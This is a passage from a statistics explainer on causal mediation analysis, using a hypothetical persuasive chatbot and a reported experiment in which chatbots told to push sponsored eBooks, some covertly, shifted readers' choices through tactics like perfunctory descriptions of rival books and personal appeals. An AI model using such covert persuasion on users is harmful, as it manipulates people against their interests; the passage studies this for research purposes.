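Pearl calls such questions "attributional" and contrasts them with questions about what effects a policy would have. He gives the example of a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when she takes the drug. The drug has no natural direct effect on her, because without the drug she would have taken no aspirin. But if a doctor gives her aspirin whether or not she takes the drug, the drug's controlled direct effect is not zero.

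Blame also depends on how many people the chatbot reached. *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects* (2026) reviews population intervention effects, which compare the actual population with one in which nobody has the exposure. People without the exposure contribute nothing to these effects, which suit harmful exposures such as smoking. If a quarter of a platform's users talked to the arguing chatbot and the rest to the neutral one, the indirect effect would average 0.75 points across all users but would still be 3.0 points among those who talked to the arguing chatbot.

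Even the 3.0 is an average, so it can't be used to tell whether flattery changed any particular user's mind. Using this figure also means accepting the neutral chatbot's friendliness. A critic who thinks a chatbot should not make anyone feel flattered would instead compare 10.2 with 6.0 and attribute 4.2 points to flattery among the arguing chatbot's users.

The controlled direct effect and the eliminated effect are the right quantities for assessing a rule that prevented anyone from feeling flattered. Under the rule, the difference between the chatbots would be 6.0 points, 3.8 fewer than before. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* warns against using natural effects for this purpose. If half of an exposure's effect passes through some intermediate, blocking the intermediate would not necessarily prevent half of the cases. In the stove example, someone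 who relied on the natural indirect effect of 3.0 points would expect the rule to remove 31 per cent of the total effect, but it would remove 39 per cent.

The same critique argues that natural direct effects have no clear policy use. In its example of hormone therapy and breast cancer, a health service could try to persuade every woman to have a mammogram, but it could not give each woman the screening she would have had without the therapy. Such a policy is easier to imagine for chatbots, where a regulator might allow ordinary courtesy and forbid any flattery beyond it. If the rule left each user feeling as she would have after talking to the neutral chatbot, it would reduce the arguing chatbot's effect by 3.0 points, not 3.8. A path-specific objective with the neutral chatbot as its default uses the same comparison, so it would reward the arguing chatbot for 7.2 points of change instead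 of 10.2.

All these predictions assume that the chatbot's arguments stay the same. A developer who removes the compliments may add other material to make up for the lost persuasion, and none of the four quantities predicts the effect of that material.

### Percent mediated

Researchers often report an indirect effect as a percentage of the total effect. *Previous antiretroviral drug use compromises standard first-line HIV therapy* uses two such percentages to study whether drug resistance explains why treatment was more likely to fail in people who had taken HIV drugs before. The proportion mediated is the natural indirect effect divided by the total effect. The proportion eliminated is, in that study, the share of the total effect that would disappear if every patient received drugs that still worked against their virus.

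For the stove chatbot, the proportion mediated is 3.0 / 9.8, or 31 per cent, when measured with the arguing chatbot, and 1.0 / 9.8, or 10 per cent, when measured with the neutral one. The proportion eliminated is 3.8 / 9.8, or 39 per cent. A headline that "flattery explains 31 per cent of AI persuasion" would therefore be useful only if it included the comparison.

Percentages are most misleading when paths have opposite signs. Suppose heavy compliments make people suspicious and lower belief by 5 points, while everything else about the chatbot raises it by 7. The total effect is 2 points, so flattery "mediates" −250 per cent of it and the other paths account for 350 per cent. If the other paths raised belief by only 5 points, the total effect would be zero and the percentage would be undefined, even though flattery still lowered belief by 5 points. For this reason, *manymome*, a software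 package for estimating indirect effects, calculates the proportion only when all the effects have the same sign.

A small total effect can make the percentage mediated imprecise even when the direct and indirect effects have the same sign. If the indirect effect is exactly 1 point and the total effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5 points, the percentage could range from 29 to 200. The documentation for *manymome* cites evidence that confidence intervals for the proportion are unreliable unless the sample is large. Reporting each effect in points, with its own interval, avoids the division and lets readers see when two paths cancel out.

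### The objection to cross-world counterfactuals

Statisticians call Y(1, M(0)) a cross-world counterfactual, because it combines what would happen under two treatments that no one can receive at the same time. In Keele's summary in *Causal Mediation Analysis in Political Science and Economics*, the political scientists Donald Green and Alan Gerber consider mediation counterfactuals "metaphysical and best avoided".

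The complaint has practical consequences. The calculation of 7.2 assumed that people who would feel flattered by the neutral chatbot respond to the arguing one like everyone else. More exactly, it assumed cross-world independence: Y(1, m) is independent of M(0) for each value of m. This makes it possible to combine averages from different experiments:

E[ Y(1, M(0)) ] = E[ Y(1, 0) ] × P(M(0) = 0) + E[ Y(1, 1) ] × P(M(0) = 1)

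Suppose 20 of 100 people would feel flattered by either chatbot, 50 only by the arguing one and 30 by neither. In the original example, feeling flattered adds 6 points to the change that the arguing chatbot causes in each group. Now suppose it adds only 1 point for the first 20, who often feel flattered and attach little importance to it, but 8 points for the 50 and still 6 for the 30.

The averages an experimenter could measure stay the same. The arguing chatbot still moves belief by an average of 6 + (20 × 1 + 50 × 8) / 100 = 10.2 points, and by an average of 12 among people who feel flattered by it. If the experimenter assigned the feeling at random, the averages with the arguing chatbot would still be 6 without the feeling and 12 with it. But the natural indirect effect is now 50 × 8 / 100 = 4.0 points instead of 3.0.

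Robins and colleagues argue that this makes natural effects different in kind from controlled ones. A four-arm experiment that randomizes both the treatment and the mediator can test an estimate of the controlled direct effect. No experiment on those two variables can test an estimate of the natural direct effect, except in the rare case where the same person can receive both treatments in turn without the first affecting her response to the second. That would be hard to arrange with beliefs, because someone who has just heard the case against stoves can't then respond as if she hadn't.

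The assumption can also fail for ordinary reasons. In *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, Andrews and Didelez (2020) imagine a study of whether knee replacement improves quality of life by increasing walking speed. A gene slows people's walking if they keep their natural knee, but not if they have an artificial one. The gene also makes surgical scars heal badly, which lowers quality of life only for those who have surgery. It never influences both walking speed and quality of life under the same treatment, so the usual check for shared causes would miss it. Yet it connects walking speed without surgery to quality of life with surgery, which the natural direct effect combines.

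They simulated this situation to see how large the error could be. When quality of life was classed as either good or poor, the error stayed within 4 percentage points in all the settings they considered realistic. In one of these settings, the true direct effect was −5.5 percentage points and the standard formula gave −1.7. Without the cross-world assumption, the data in that case were compatible with any direct effect from −42 to 57 points. The precision of the answer therefore came mostly from the assumption, even though the answer was off by only 3.8 points.

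Pearl argues that people have good reasons to ask cross-world questions. In his example, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. The manufacturer wants to know whether a version without the headaches would still be effective. Fixing everyone's aspirin at one level would give the wrong answer, because patients would still take different amounts for other reasons. He also quotes an American court, which described the central question in discrimination cases as whether the employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. The answer is a natural direct effect, whether or not anyone can run the experiment.

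Given a causal graph, researchers can infer some counterfactuals from physical experiments, and Shpitser and Pearl (2012) worked out which ones in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*. But the inference depends on which arrows are missing from the graph, and critics doubt that researchers can justify the assumptions behind leaving them out.

Robins and colleagues partly solved this problem using another example that had been offered in defence of natural effects. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in cigarettes cause them only in other ways. Smoking a nicotine-free cigarette would then combine the other harms of smoking with a non-smoker's blood pressure, which is the required cross-world combination. Once such cigarettes exist, researchers can test the prediction by giving them to people. Separable effects generalise this idea. They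 are the effects of changing parts of the treatment, and they require no experiment on the mediator.

The equivalent for the stove chatbot would be a version without compliments. It would reproduce Y(1, M(0)) only if the compliments affected belief solely by making people feel flattered, and the rest of the conversation made them feel no more flattered than the neutral chatbot does. Neither condition held in the earlier example, where the compliments also made the chatbot seem attentive and its patient replies also made people feel flattered.

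The dispute is still open. Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, call both the natural effects and the assumptions behind them controversial, and look for conditions under which ordinary, single-world quantities could replace those effects. One of their solutions uses a trait, fixed before treatment, that determines who can respond. In the stove chatbot example, the trait could belong to exactly the 70 per cent of people who would feel flattered by the arguing chatbot, and nobody else could feel flattered by either chatbot. The trait would then determine each person's M(1) before the conversation. If researchers could measure the trait, they could check part of the assumption by seeing whether the trait predicted who felt flattered.

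That would help with the 1.0-point indirect effect, which depends on Y(0, M(1)), but not with the 3.0-point effect, which depends on Y(1, M(0)). Nabi and Benkeser's conditions for replacing M(0) require that the treatment never switches the mediator on, but the arguing chatbot makes many more people feel flattered. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that the conditions are plausible in most settings. Other researchers estimate different effects, such as interventional effects, which replace each person's own M(0) with a random draw from the values found in the control group. Andrews and Didelez accept the objections but still consider natural effects useful, and they recommend reporting the range of values that remain possible without assuming cross-world independence.

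## Sequential ignorability and why randomising the chatbot does not secure it

To estimate the 3.0-point effect of flattery with the arguing chatbot, researchers need to know how much feeling flattered changes what a person believes. The calculations above assumed they already knew this. But the coin toss decides only which chatbot a person talks to, and whether she then feels flattered depends partly on her own traits. If those traits also affect what she believes about stoves, comparing flattered and unflattered people mixes the effect of flattery with the effect of the traits.

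### Two assumptions under one name

Sequential ignorability is the assumption that no such mixing occurs. Imai and colleagues state it in two parts. T is the treatment, X is a set of characteristics measured before the conversation, such as age and education, and ⊥ means "is statistically independent of":

Part 1: { Y(t′, m), M(t) } ⊥ T | X = x

Part 2: Y(t′, m) ⊥ M(t) | T = t, X = x

Both parts must hold for every mediator value m, every x, and either chatbot in place of t and t′. Each mediator value must also be possible with each chatbot for people of every kind. For example, if no one over sixty felt flattered by the neutral chatbot, there would be no data on how people over sixty respond when they feel flattered by it.

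The first part of sequential ignorability is that people who get the arguing chatbot are no different, on average, from people who get the neutral one, both in how flattered each chatbot would make them feel and in what they would then believe. Randomising the chatbot guarantees this, even if the researchers measure nothing in X.

The second part requires that, among people who talked to the same chatbot and have the same X, whether a person felt flattered is independent of what she would believe if she felt flattered and of what she would believe if she didn't. Since t and t′ can be different chatbots, it also includes the cross-world independence discussed earlier.

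Randomisation can't secure the second part of sequential ignorability, because that part compares people who were assigned to the same group. Within each group, the analysis is an observational study, with all the usual problems. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser (2012), in *Semiparametric Theory for Causal Mediation Analysis*, note that experimenters cannot enforce this part "even by randomization". Experimenters have to defend it with what they know about the subject.

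If both parts hold, the average that no group can reveal becomes a calculation from ordinary data:

E[ Y(1, M(0)) ] = Σ E[ Y | T = 1, M = m, X = x ] × P(M = m | T = 0, X = x) × P(X = x)

The sum runs over all values of m and x. The first term is the average belief of people who talked to the arguing chatbot and felt a given amount of flattery. The second is how common that amount was after the neutral chatbot. Researchers can estimate both without controlling how flattered anyone feels.

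Baron and Kenny's regressions are a special case. The analyst estimates the chatbot's effect on the mediator and the slope of belief on the mediator among people with the same chatbot, then multiplies the two. Imai and colleagues explain that the product equals the indirect effect if sequential ignorability holds, the relations are linear, and the chatbot and the mediator don't interact.

### What else differs between people who feel flattered and people who don't

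Agreeable people may enjoy compliments more than others and may also concede points more readily. If so, an analyst who ignores agreeableness will find that people who enjoyed the compliments changed their minds more, and will attribute to flattery some of the change that agreeableness caused.

Prior knowledge can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Someone who has read about air pollution may accept the chatbot's figure for smoke particles because she has seen it before. Her belief may also change very little, since she already thought stoves were dangerous. Acceptance of accurate claims would then be associated with small changes in belief, and the information path would look weaker than it is.

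Engagement is a third possible confounder. A person who writes long, careful messages draws more facts out of the chatbot and probably accepts more of them. She also spends ten minutes thinking hard about stoves, which could change her mind whatever the chatbot says.

There is some evidence that such traits matter. In Talk2AI, the Italian study in which Carrillo and colleagues scored conversations for emotion and fallacies, 770 adults talked to a language model once a week for four weeks about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. People who trusted language models more, were more agreeable and extraverted, or enjoyed effortful thinking reported that their opinions had changed more. The length of a person's first message, a rough measure of engagement, helped predict how firmly they stood by their original arguments.

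The study's statistical models predict people's answers and do not divide an effect into paths, although its title describes persuasion "via trust in AI and emotional appeals". The researchers randomised which of four language models each person talked to, with no neutral conversation for comparison. They measured trust before each conversation, so it is better seen as a moderator of that conversation's effect. They also warn that the ratings of opinion change may reflect a feeling of having been influenced more than a lasting change of belief. The traits are therefore good candidates for X in a mediation analysis, though each must still be shown to affect a particular mediator as well as belief.

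Researchers can measure agreeableness with a short questionnaire and prior knowledge with a quiz. A harder problem is that the chatbot adapts its tactics to each user, whereas everyone in the same group of a printed-leaflet study reads the same words. If a user says that her daughter has asthma, the chatbot may describe frightening asthma attacks, but the daughter's asthma may make her worry about smoke even if the chatbot never mentions it. The same problem arises if the chatbot responds to hostility with compliments.

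### A confounder that looks like a mediator

The size of the problem is easiest to see in a case where we know the truth. Let U be a person's general tendency to worry, and let e stand for everything else that affects her anxiety that afternoon. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they are unrelated to each other and to the coin toss. Anxiety M and belief Y, measured from their averages in the neutral group, are:

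M = T + U + e

Y = 3T + 3U

The arguing chatbot raises anxiety by 1 point and belief by 3. Worriers are more anxious and also more inclined to think that stoves are dangerous. But anxiety (M) doesn't appear in the equation for belief (Y), so changing someone's anxiety would not change her belief, and the indirect effect through anxiety is exactly zero.

An analyst who hasn't measured U regresses belief on the chatbot and anxiety. Among people with the same chatbot, the slope of belief on anxiety is their covariance divided by the variance of anxiety:

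slope = 3 × Var(U) / (Var(U) + Var(e)) = 3 / 2 = 1.5

The estimated indirect effect is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 points, and the estimated direct effect is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 points. The analysis therefore attributes half of the chatbot's effect to a feeling that had no influence. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this error.

The estimated direct effect of a treatment can be biased even when the treatment is randomised. Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, explains why with two students, Siri and Alexa. Alexa's calculus class had weekly quizzes, which make people study more, and Siri's did not, yet both studied for 28 hours. Siri must have had some other reason to study so much, such as a love of mathematics, so we should expect her to do better in the exam. Among students who studied equally, we should therefore expect those who had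 quizzes to do worse, even though quizzes help.

Likewise, if two people are equally anxious, one after hearing about wood smoke and the other after chatting about travel, the second is probably more of a worrier. In the example, U averages half a point higher in the neutral group than among equally anxious people in the other group. Half a point of U adds 1.5 points to belief, which is the amount by which the regression underestimates the direct effect. The coin toss made the two groups equally prone to worry, but comparing people with the same anxiety made them unequal.

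The error grows as U accounts for more of the variation in anxiety. If e had no variance, the slope would be 3 and the regression would attribute the entire effect to anxiety. In data that Simonsohn simulated, a variable that carries none of an effect appears to carry all of it. He expects this kind of bias in most published mediation analyses, because researchers usually pick a mediator they have reason to think is related to the outcome, and such mediators tend to share causes with the outcome outside the experiment.

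Measuring U would solve the problem here. Among people with the same tendency to worry, anxiety varies only because of e, which is unrelated to belief, so the slope falls to zero. A poor questionnaire about worrying would remove only part of the error. And in real data, the analyst cannot know whether there is another U that nobody thought of.

### How chatbots sold books

An experiment on shopping illustrates these difficulties. Salvi and colleagues asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Unknown to most of them, the software marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the rest. Someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

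| What the participant used | When | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | January 2026 | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally | January 2026 | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | January 2026 | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with "Sponsored" labels and a warning | February 2026 | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | February 2026 | 40.7% |

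Instructing the chatbot to persuade had a large effect, while replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. The pattern was similar for all five language models. The outcome is a choice of book rather than a belief, but the total effect is as secure as any in this field. When the researchers offered a dollar instead of the book, people who had faced a persuading chatbot kept their choice about as often as everyone else, so they hadn't chosen the book merely to be polite to the chatbot.

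The researchers then asked which tactics produced the effect. They defined eleven strategies, six that promote a book and five that disparage one. For each conversation, they calculated how much more often the model used each strategy to favour sponsored books than to favour the others. Three language models coded the transcripts, and a strategy counted only if all three agreed. The mediators here are features of the messages, not states of the reader.

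The mediation analysis compares the persuading chatbots with one another, mainly the open one (61.2 per cent) with the concealed one (40.7), so it doesn't cover the whole 38.8-point difference between the persuading chatbot and the search page. "Open" means only that the model wasn't instructed to hide what it was doing, not that participants were told. Models instructed to hide this toned down several strategies. For example, they gave the other books flat, perfunctory descriptions 8 percentage points more often than sponsored ones, compared with 42 points for the open chatbot.

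All eleven strategies went into one regression together, as parallel mediators:

Choice = Σ βₖ × strategyₖ + condition + language model + condition × language model + error

Multiplying each βₖ by the difference in how much the open and concealed chatbots used that strategy, then adding up the products, gives 11.8 of the 20.5 points, or 57 per cent, with an interval from 5.9 to 17.6 points. The other 8.8 points remain after adjusting for the strategies (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding).

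Three strategies were clearly associated with choosing a sponsored book: caveats and warnings about the other books (a coefficient of 20.9 points), perfunctory descriptions of them (18.9), and personal appeals that tied the sponsored book to the reader's own tastes (11.8). Each strategy's path depends on both its coefficient and how much the instruction changed its use, so the largest coefficient doesn't give the largest path. Using the published averages, perfunctory descriptions account for roughly 6.4 points of the gap, personal appeals for 3.8 and caveats for 3.6. These add up to more than the 11.8-point total for all eleven strategies, so the other eight must together subtract slightly from it.

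Salvi and colleagues warn that these coefficients are "partial associations rather than causal effects", because the model chose its strategies in response to each conversation. They can't rule out that the model tried harder to persuade readers who were already easier to persuade. For instance, a reader who asks for "something good for the beach" gives the model more room to praise one book and play down another than a reader who wants a particular author, and she might also be more willing to take whatever it suggests. Use of the strategies would then correlate with sales even if the strategies had no effect.

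The regression adjusts for the condition and the language model but not for anything about the reader or her request. Her first request would be a useful covariate, because she writes it before seeing any recommendation. The regression also gives each strategy the same coefficient in every condition, which assumes that a caveat about a rival book works equally well whether or not the condition calls for subtlety.

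Even the first part of sequential ignorability is slightly less secure than usual here. The open condition ran from 19 to 26 January and the concealed one from 9 to 11 February, so participants were not randomly assigned between them. Both samples came from the same recruitment site with the same screening, so they probably differ little. The labelled and concealed chatbots ran side by side in February, with participants randomised between them, and the gap was still 14.8 points.

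A second analysis used measurements of linguistic style instead of strategies, and accounted for 74 per cent of the 20.5-point gap. Most of this came from word count, because models wrote less about books that weren't sponsored. The 57 per cent from the first analysis and the 74 per cent from this one add up to more than 100 because the two sets of mediators overlap, as a perfunctory description is also a short one. With both sets in the regression, only 1.7 points of the gap remained. This does not show that the mediators explain nearly all of the gap, because a mediator that shares causes with the outcome can also absorb a gap, as anxiety did in the example with U. The analysis is good evidence about how models behave when told to hide their purpose, but much weaker evidence that a shop could reduce the effect by 11.8 points by banning the eleven strategies.

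### Making people anxious is not the same as persuading them through anxiety

Many researchers avoid regressions like this one. They take the simpler approach of showing that the treatment changed the mediator as well as the outcome, and suggest that the mediator is therefore part of the explanation. In *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024) call this an intermediate outcome test. Of the 487 empirical articles they reviewed from three leading political science journals, 161 tested a causal mechanism. About 40 per cent of those used intermediate outcome tests, and only 16 articles used formal mediation analysis.

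Randomising the chatbot lets us estimate its effect on the mediator and its effect on belief, but not whether the mediator changed the belief. If the arguing chatbot makes people more anxious and more worried about stoves, these could be two separate results of the same conversation. Similarly, in the experiments on sycophancy, the affirming model raised both trust and conviction, but that doesn't show whether trust produced any of the conviction.

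People also respond differently, which makes the averages misleading. Treat anxiety as something a person either feels or doesn't, so that the chatbot can make her anxious, calm her, or leave her as she was. The indirect effect is then:

(share made anxious × effect of anxiety on belief among them) − (share calmed × effect of anxiety on belief among them)

The chatbot might make half the participants anxious, while anxiety affects belief only in the other half, whose anxiety the chatbot doesn't change. The chatbot would then raise anxiety on average, and anxiety would raise belief on average, but the indirect effect would still be zero. Evidence from another study that anxious people become more worried about stoves wouldn't be enough to establish an indirect effect, because the people in whom that happens may not be the ones the chatbot makes anxious.

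The test can also miss a path that exists, because effects on different people can cancel out in the average. Say the chatbot makes 30 per cent of people anxious and calms another 30 per cent, perhaps by replacing vague dread with precise figures. Average anxiety doesn't change. If anxiety raises belief by 10 points in the first group and has no effect in the second, the indirect effect is still 0.3 × 10 = 3 points.

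Blackwell and colleagues show that the test can rule out a path if the treatment never moves anyone's mediator in the unexpected direction, an assumption they call monotonic mediator response. The assumption may be reasonable for a chatbot instructed to frighten people, but it is less so for one that adapts to each user, because it could alarm one person and reassure another. Researchers can refute the assumption by finding a subgroup in which the average effect on the mediator has the wrong sign. Finding none doesn't prove it, because people who respond in opposite ways may be in the same subgroup.

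### What the data allow without the assumption

A researcher who rejects the second part of sequential ignorability can still ask which indirect effects are compatible with the data. In their paper on experimental designs, Imai and colleagues derived the narrowest possible range of these effects when the mediator and the outcome each have two values, and this range always includes zero.

Any pattern we observe within a group could have arisen among people whose beliefs don't depend on the mediator. For example, if flattered people are convinced more often, they may be more agreeable people who would have been convinced anyway. The indirect effect would then be zero, and the data from a single experiment can never rule this out.

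The stove experiment can illustrate how wide the range is. Let the outcome be whether a person ends up convinced that stoves are dangerous. As before, 20 per cent of people feel flattered after the neutral chatbot and 70 per cent after the arguing one. The results for the arguing chatbot are:

| After the arguing chatbot | Not convinced | Convinced |
|---|---|---|
| Does not feel flattered | 20% | 10% |
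| Feels flattered | 20% | 50% |

In total, 60 per cent are convinced. To find the indirect effect, we need to know what percentage would have been convinced by the same arguments with only as much flattery as the neutral chatbot provides. Without further assumptions, that figure could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, so the indirect effect lies between 60 − 100 = −40 and 60 − 0 = 60 percentage points. With other figures the formulas can give a narrower range, but never one that determines whether the effect is positive or negative.

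If the arguing chatbot never makes anyone feel less flattered, only the 50 per cent of people whom it newly flatters can contribute to the indirect effect. The range then shrinks to between −20 and 50 points, which still includes zero. Under sequential ignorability, the same data that gave both ranges give a single estimate of 19 points. About 71 per cent of flattered people and 33 per cent of the others were convinced, and this difference of 38 points is multiplied by the 50 per cent whom the chatbot newly flatters.

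Blackwell and colleagues applied these bounds to a field experiment in Santiago. The original researchers randomly sent some of about 500 university students on an hour's tour of a museum about the victims of the Pinochet dictatorship, then asked all of them about their emotions and their views on democracy. After splitting each measure at its median, Blackwell and colleagues found that the tour raised the share of students with strong negative emotions by 46 percentage points and the share with strong support for democratic institutions by 15 points. The bounds on the indirect effect through negative emotions run from −22 to 80 points, so they do not confirm the original researchers' suggestion that the emotional experience was an important path. The monotonicity assumption seems plausible for such a museum, but the bounds include zero even under that assumption.

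In a second experiment, people read and summarised a story about a transgender person or an undocumented immigrant. This reduced prejudice by about 3 points and increased concern for the group's suffering by 4. The bounds on the indirect effect through concern were −39 to 50 points. Assuming monotonicity narrowed them to −5 to 4.3, so under that assumption a small effect on the mediator does imply a small indirect effect. But concern could still account for all of the 3-point reduction or none, and monotonicity probably fails in this experiment, because the researchers estimated a negative effect on concern in some subgroups.

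### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

The bounds allow for hidden causes of any strength, while sequential ignorability allows for none. Sensitivity analysis covers the ground in between, by calculating how the estimate changes as the assumption becomes less true. Imai and colleagues do this with the errors of two regressions:

M = α₂ + aT + ε₂

Y = α₃ + cT + bM + ε₃

The error ε₂ is the part of a person's anxiety that the chatbot doesn't explain, and ε₃ is the part of her belief that neither the chatbot nor her anxiety explains. Both equations can include covariates measured beforehand. The correlation between the two errors, ρ, is zero under sequential ignorability. If some people are more prone to worry than others, and this raises both their anxiety and their belief, ρ is positive.

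The data can't reveal ρ, so the analyst tries different values. In a linear model the indirect effect for each value is:

a × (s_Y / s_M) × [ r − ρ × √( (1 − r²) / (1 − ρ²) ) ]

Here r is the correlation between anxiety and belief among people with the same chatbot and covariates, and s_Y and s_M are the standard deviations of belief and anxiety among those people. In the example with U, a is 1, s_Y is 3, s_M is √2 and r is 0.71, which gives:

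| Assumed ρ | Estimated indirect effect |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.9 | −1.6 |

The analyst usually reports the value of ρ at which the mediated effect is zero. Imai and colleagues did this when they reanalysed the immigration experiment. The threatening story about a Latino immigrant raised the probability that a participant wanted much less immigration by 19.5 percentage points. Under sequential ignorability, 10.5 of those points (54 per cent) came through anxiety. The estimate of the effect through anxiety falls to zero when ρ is 0.43, and its 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero when ρ is above 0.34.

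We can translate a correlation between errors into the strength of a hidden trait. If a single trait is responsible for the correlation, ρ² equals the share of the leftover variation in the mediator that the trait explains, multiplied by the share it explains in the outcome. To bring the estimate in the immigration study to zero, a trait such as a general disposition to fear would have to explain about 43 per cent of the leftover variation in anxiety and the same share in opinion, or less of one and more of the other. The analysis adjusted for education, age, income and gender but not for fear disposition or ideology. Whether 43 per cent is a lot depends on how well such traits predict anxiety and opinion, which researchers could measure in a similar sample.

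A high threshold does not show that the indirect effect is real. In the example with U, the threshold is 0.71, well above the 0.43 of the immigration study, yet the true indirect effect is zero. In a linear model, the formula gives an effect of zero when ρ equals r, so the threshold is just the correlation between mediator and outcome within each group. Anything that strengthens this correlation raises the threshold, including the hidden cause the analyst is worried about. Imai and colleagues suggest comparing thresholds across studies, and mention another experiment on news stories with a threshold of 0.48. That comparison is informative only if the hidden causes in the two studies are about equally strong.

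Imai and colleagues state that no value of ρ can serve as a cutoff for judging a result robust. The method also assumes that the researcher has the causal order right. If people first decide that stoves are dangerous and then become anxious, the two equations are wrong, and changing ρ doesn't correct them.

Finally, the analysis covers only hidden causes that the treatment doesn't affect, such as a lasting tendency to worry. This excludes post-treatment confounders, which a conversation with an adaptive chatbot can produce at every turn. For example, the arguing chatbot makes a claim, the user objects, and the chatbot responds with a compliment or a frightening statistic. Her objection is partly a result of the treatment, and it affects both how she feels at the end and what she believes.

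## Paths that influence one another

The user's objection is a post-treatment confounder, a variable that the treatment changes and that affects both the mediator and the outcome. The four mediators can also confound one another in this way. Facts can frighten people, and compliments can make them trust later claims. Fear can also affect which facts people take in. A frightened parent may remember the figure for asthma attacks but miss the one for how much a better chimney helps.

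Miles (2022) points out in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that even a well-controlled randomised experiment can't rule out such variables. Randomly assigning people to conversations doesn't stop one effect of a conversation from influencing another.

Measuring the variable doesn't solve the problem either. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* notes that ignoring a post-treatment confounder leaves the comparison confounded, while adjusting for it in the usual way means adjusting for something the treatment caused. Suppose the confounder is trust in the chatbot. If the analyst ignores it, she may attribute changes in belief to accepted claims when people were simply deferring to a chatbot they trusted. If she adjusts for trust as she would for age or education, she leaves out the claims that people accepted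 only because the chatbot had won their trust.

### Flattery, trust and accepted claims

The following arrows make up a small graph of the stove experiment:

chatbot → flattery → trust → accepted claims → belief

chatbot → accepted claims

trust → belief

chatbot → belief

"Flattery" here means feeling flattered. Trust has two arrows leaving it because a person who trusts the chatbot may accept more of its claims and may also defer to its conclusion without considering the claims.

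Suppose all the relations are linear. The arguing chatbot raises the feeling of being flattered by 2 points, and each of those points adds 1 point of trust. Each point of trust adds 1 point of belief through deference and also leads people to accept half a claim more on average. The chatbot's clear explanations lead them to accept another 2 claims, regardless of trust. Each accepted claim adds 2 points of belief, and everything else about the chatbot adds 1 point, so the total effect is 9 points.

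| Part of the effect | Points | Recoverable without linearity? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot → belief | 1 | Yes |
| Chatbot → claims → belief | 2 × 2 = 4 | Yes |
| Chatbot → flattery → trust → belief | 2 × 1 × 1 = 2 | No |
| Chatbot → flattery → trust → claims → belief | 2 × 1 × 0.5 × 2 = 2 | No |
| Everything through flattery | 2 + 2 = 4 | Yes |
| Everything through accepted claims | 4 + 2 = 6 | No |
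| Everything through flattery or accepted claims | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | Yes |

*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) follows the usual convention, which counts a route as passing through the mediator even if it passes through another variable first. Under that convention, 6 points of the effect pass through accepted claims and 4 pass through flattery. These add up to 10 points, more than the total effect, because both figures include the route from flattery through trust to claims.

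The last column follows from a result by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*. To isolate the effect along chosen paths, they leave some arrows in the graph open and block the rest. A blocked arrow still works, but it transmits the value that the variable at its tail would have had under the control condition, here the neutral chatbot. The effect can't be recovered if any variable between treatment and outcome has all three of the following:

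- an open route leading to it from the treatment
- an open route leading from it to the outcome
- a blocked route leading from it to the outcome

Avin and colleagues call such a variable a recanting witness, because it has to take the value it would have with the treatment on one path and the value it would have without it on another. Trust is a recanting witness for the effect through accepted claims. It must take its value under the arguing chatbot when it influences which claims people accept, and its value under the neutral chatbot when it makes them defer.

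Each effect that can still be identified is equivalent to one defined by blocking only arrows that leave the treatment. In the stove graph, those arrows lead to flattery, to accepted claims and straight to belief. Researchers may therefore be able to divide the effect by the first step of each path, but they generally can't divide it again at later steps. They also need to assume that no two variables in the graph share a hidden cause, and the calculation relies on the cross-world independence assumption that critics of natural effects reject.

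The original example concerns AZT, an early AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia, for which patients take antibiotics, and headaches, for which they take painkillers. Researchers might want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. They can't find out, because pneumonia also affects survival directly and is therefore a recanting witness. They can answer the corresponding question about painkillers, because headaches affect survival in this graph only through painkillers. Similarly, researchers could recover the effect through accepted claims if trust influenced belief only by making people accept claims, with no direct arrow from trust to belief.

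### Two populations that no experiment can tell apart

Avin and colleagues prove their result by constructing two models that agree in every possible experiment but give different path-specific effects. Their construction also works with stoves. Suppose both chatbots mention the same figure about wood smoke, the neutral one in passing, and that people accept the figure exactly when they trust the chatbot. The arguing chatbot raises a person's belief by 12 points if she both trusts it and accepts the figure. Otherwise her belief doesn't change, and the neutral chatbot never changes it. Now take two populations of 30 people:

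| People who trust | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Only the neutral chatbot | 10 | 0 |
| Only the arguing chatbot | 20 | 10 |
| Both | 0 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 10 |

In each population, 10 people would trust the neutral chatbot and 20 would trust the arguing one, so the total effect is 20 × 12 / 30 = 8 points. No experiment could tell the populations apart, even one that set trust and acceptance at will, because the experimenter never sees the same person's trust under both chatbots.

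To find the effect through accepted claims, we keep the arguing chatbot and each person's trust in it, but give them the acceptance they would have had after the neutral chatbot. Only people who trust both chatbots would still change their minds. The first population has no such people, so all 8 points came through accepted claims. The second has ten, who would still contribute an average of 4 points, so only 4 came through accepted claims.

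An analyst could rule out the first population by assuming that nobody trusts the arguing chatbot less than the neutral one. That assumption may be hard to defend for a chatbot that argues with people. She could also assume linearity, which Avin and colleagues mention as an exception to their result. But the example breaks that assumption, because trust and acceptance have an effect only in combination.

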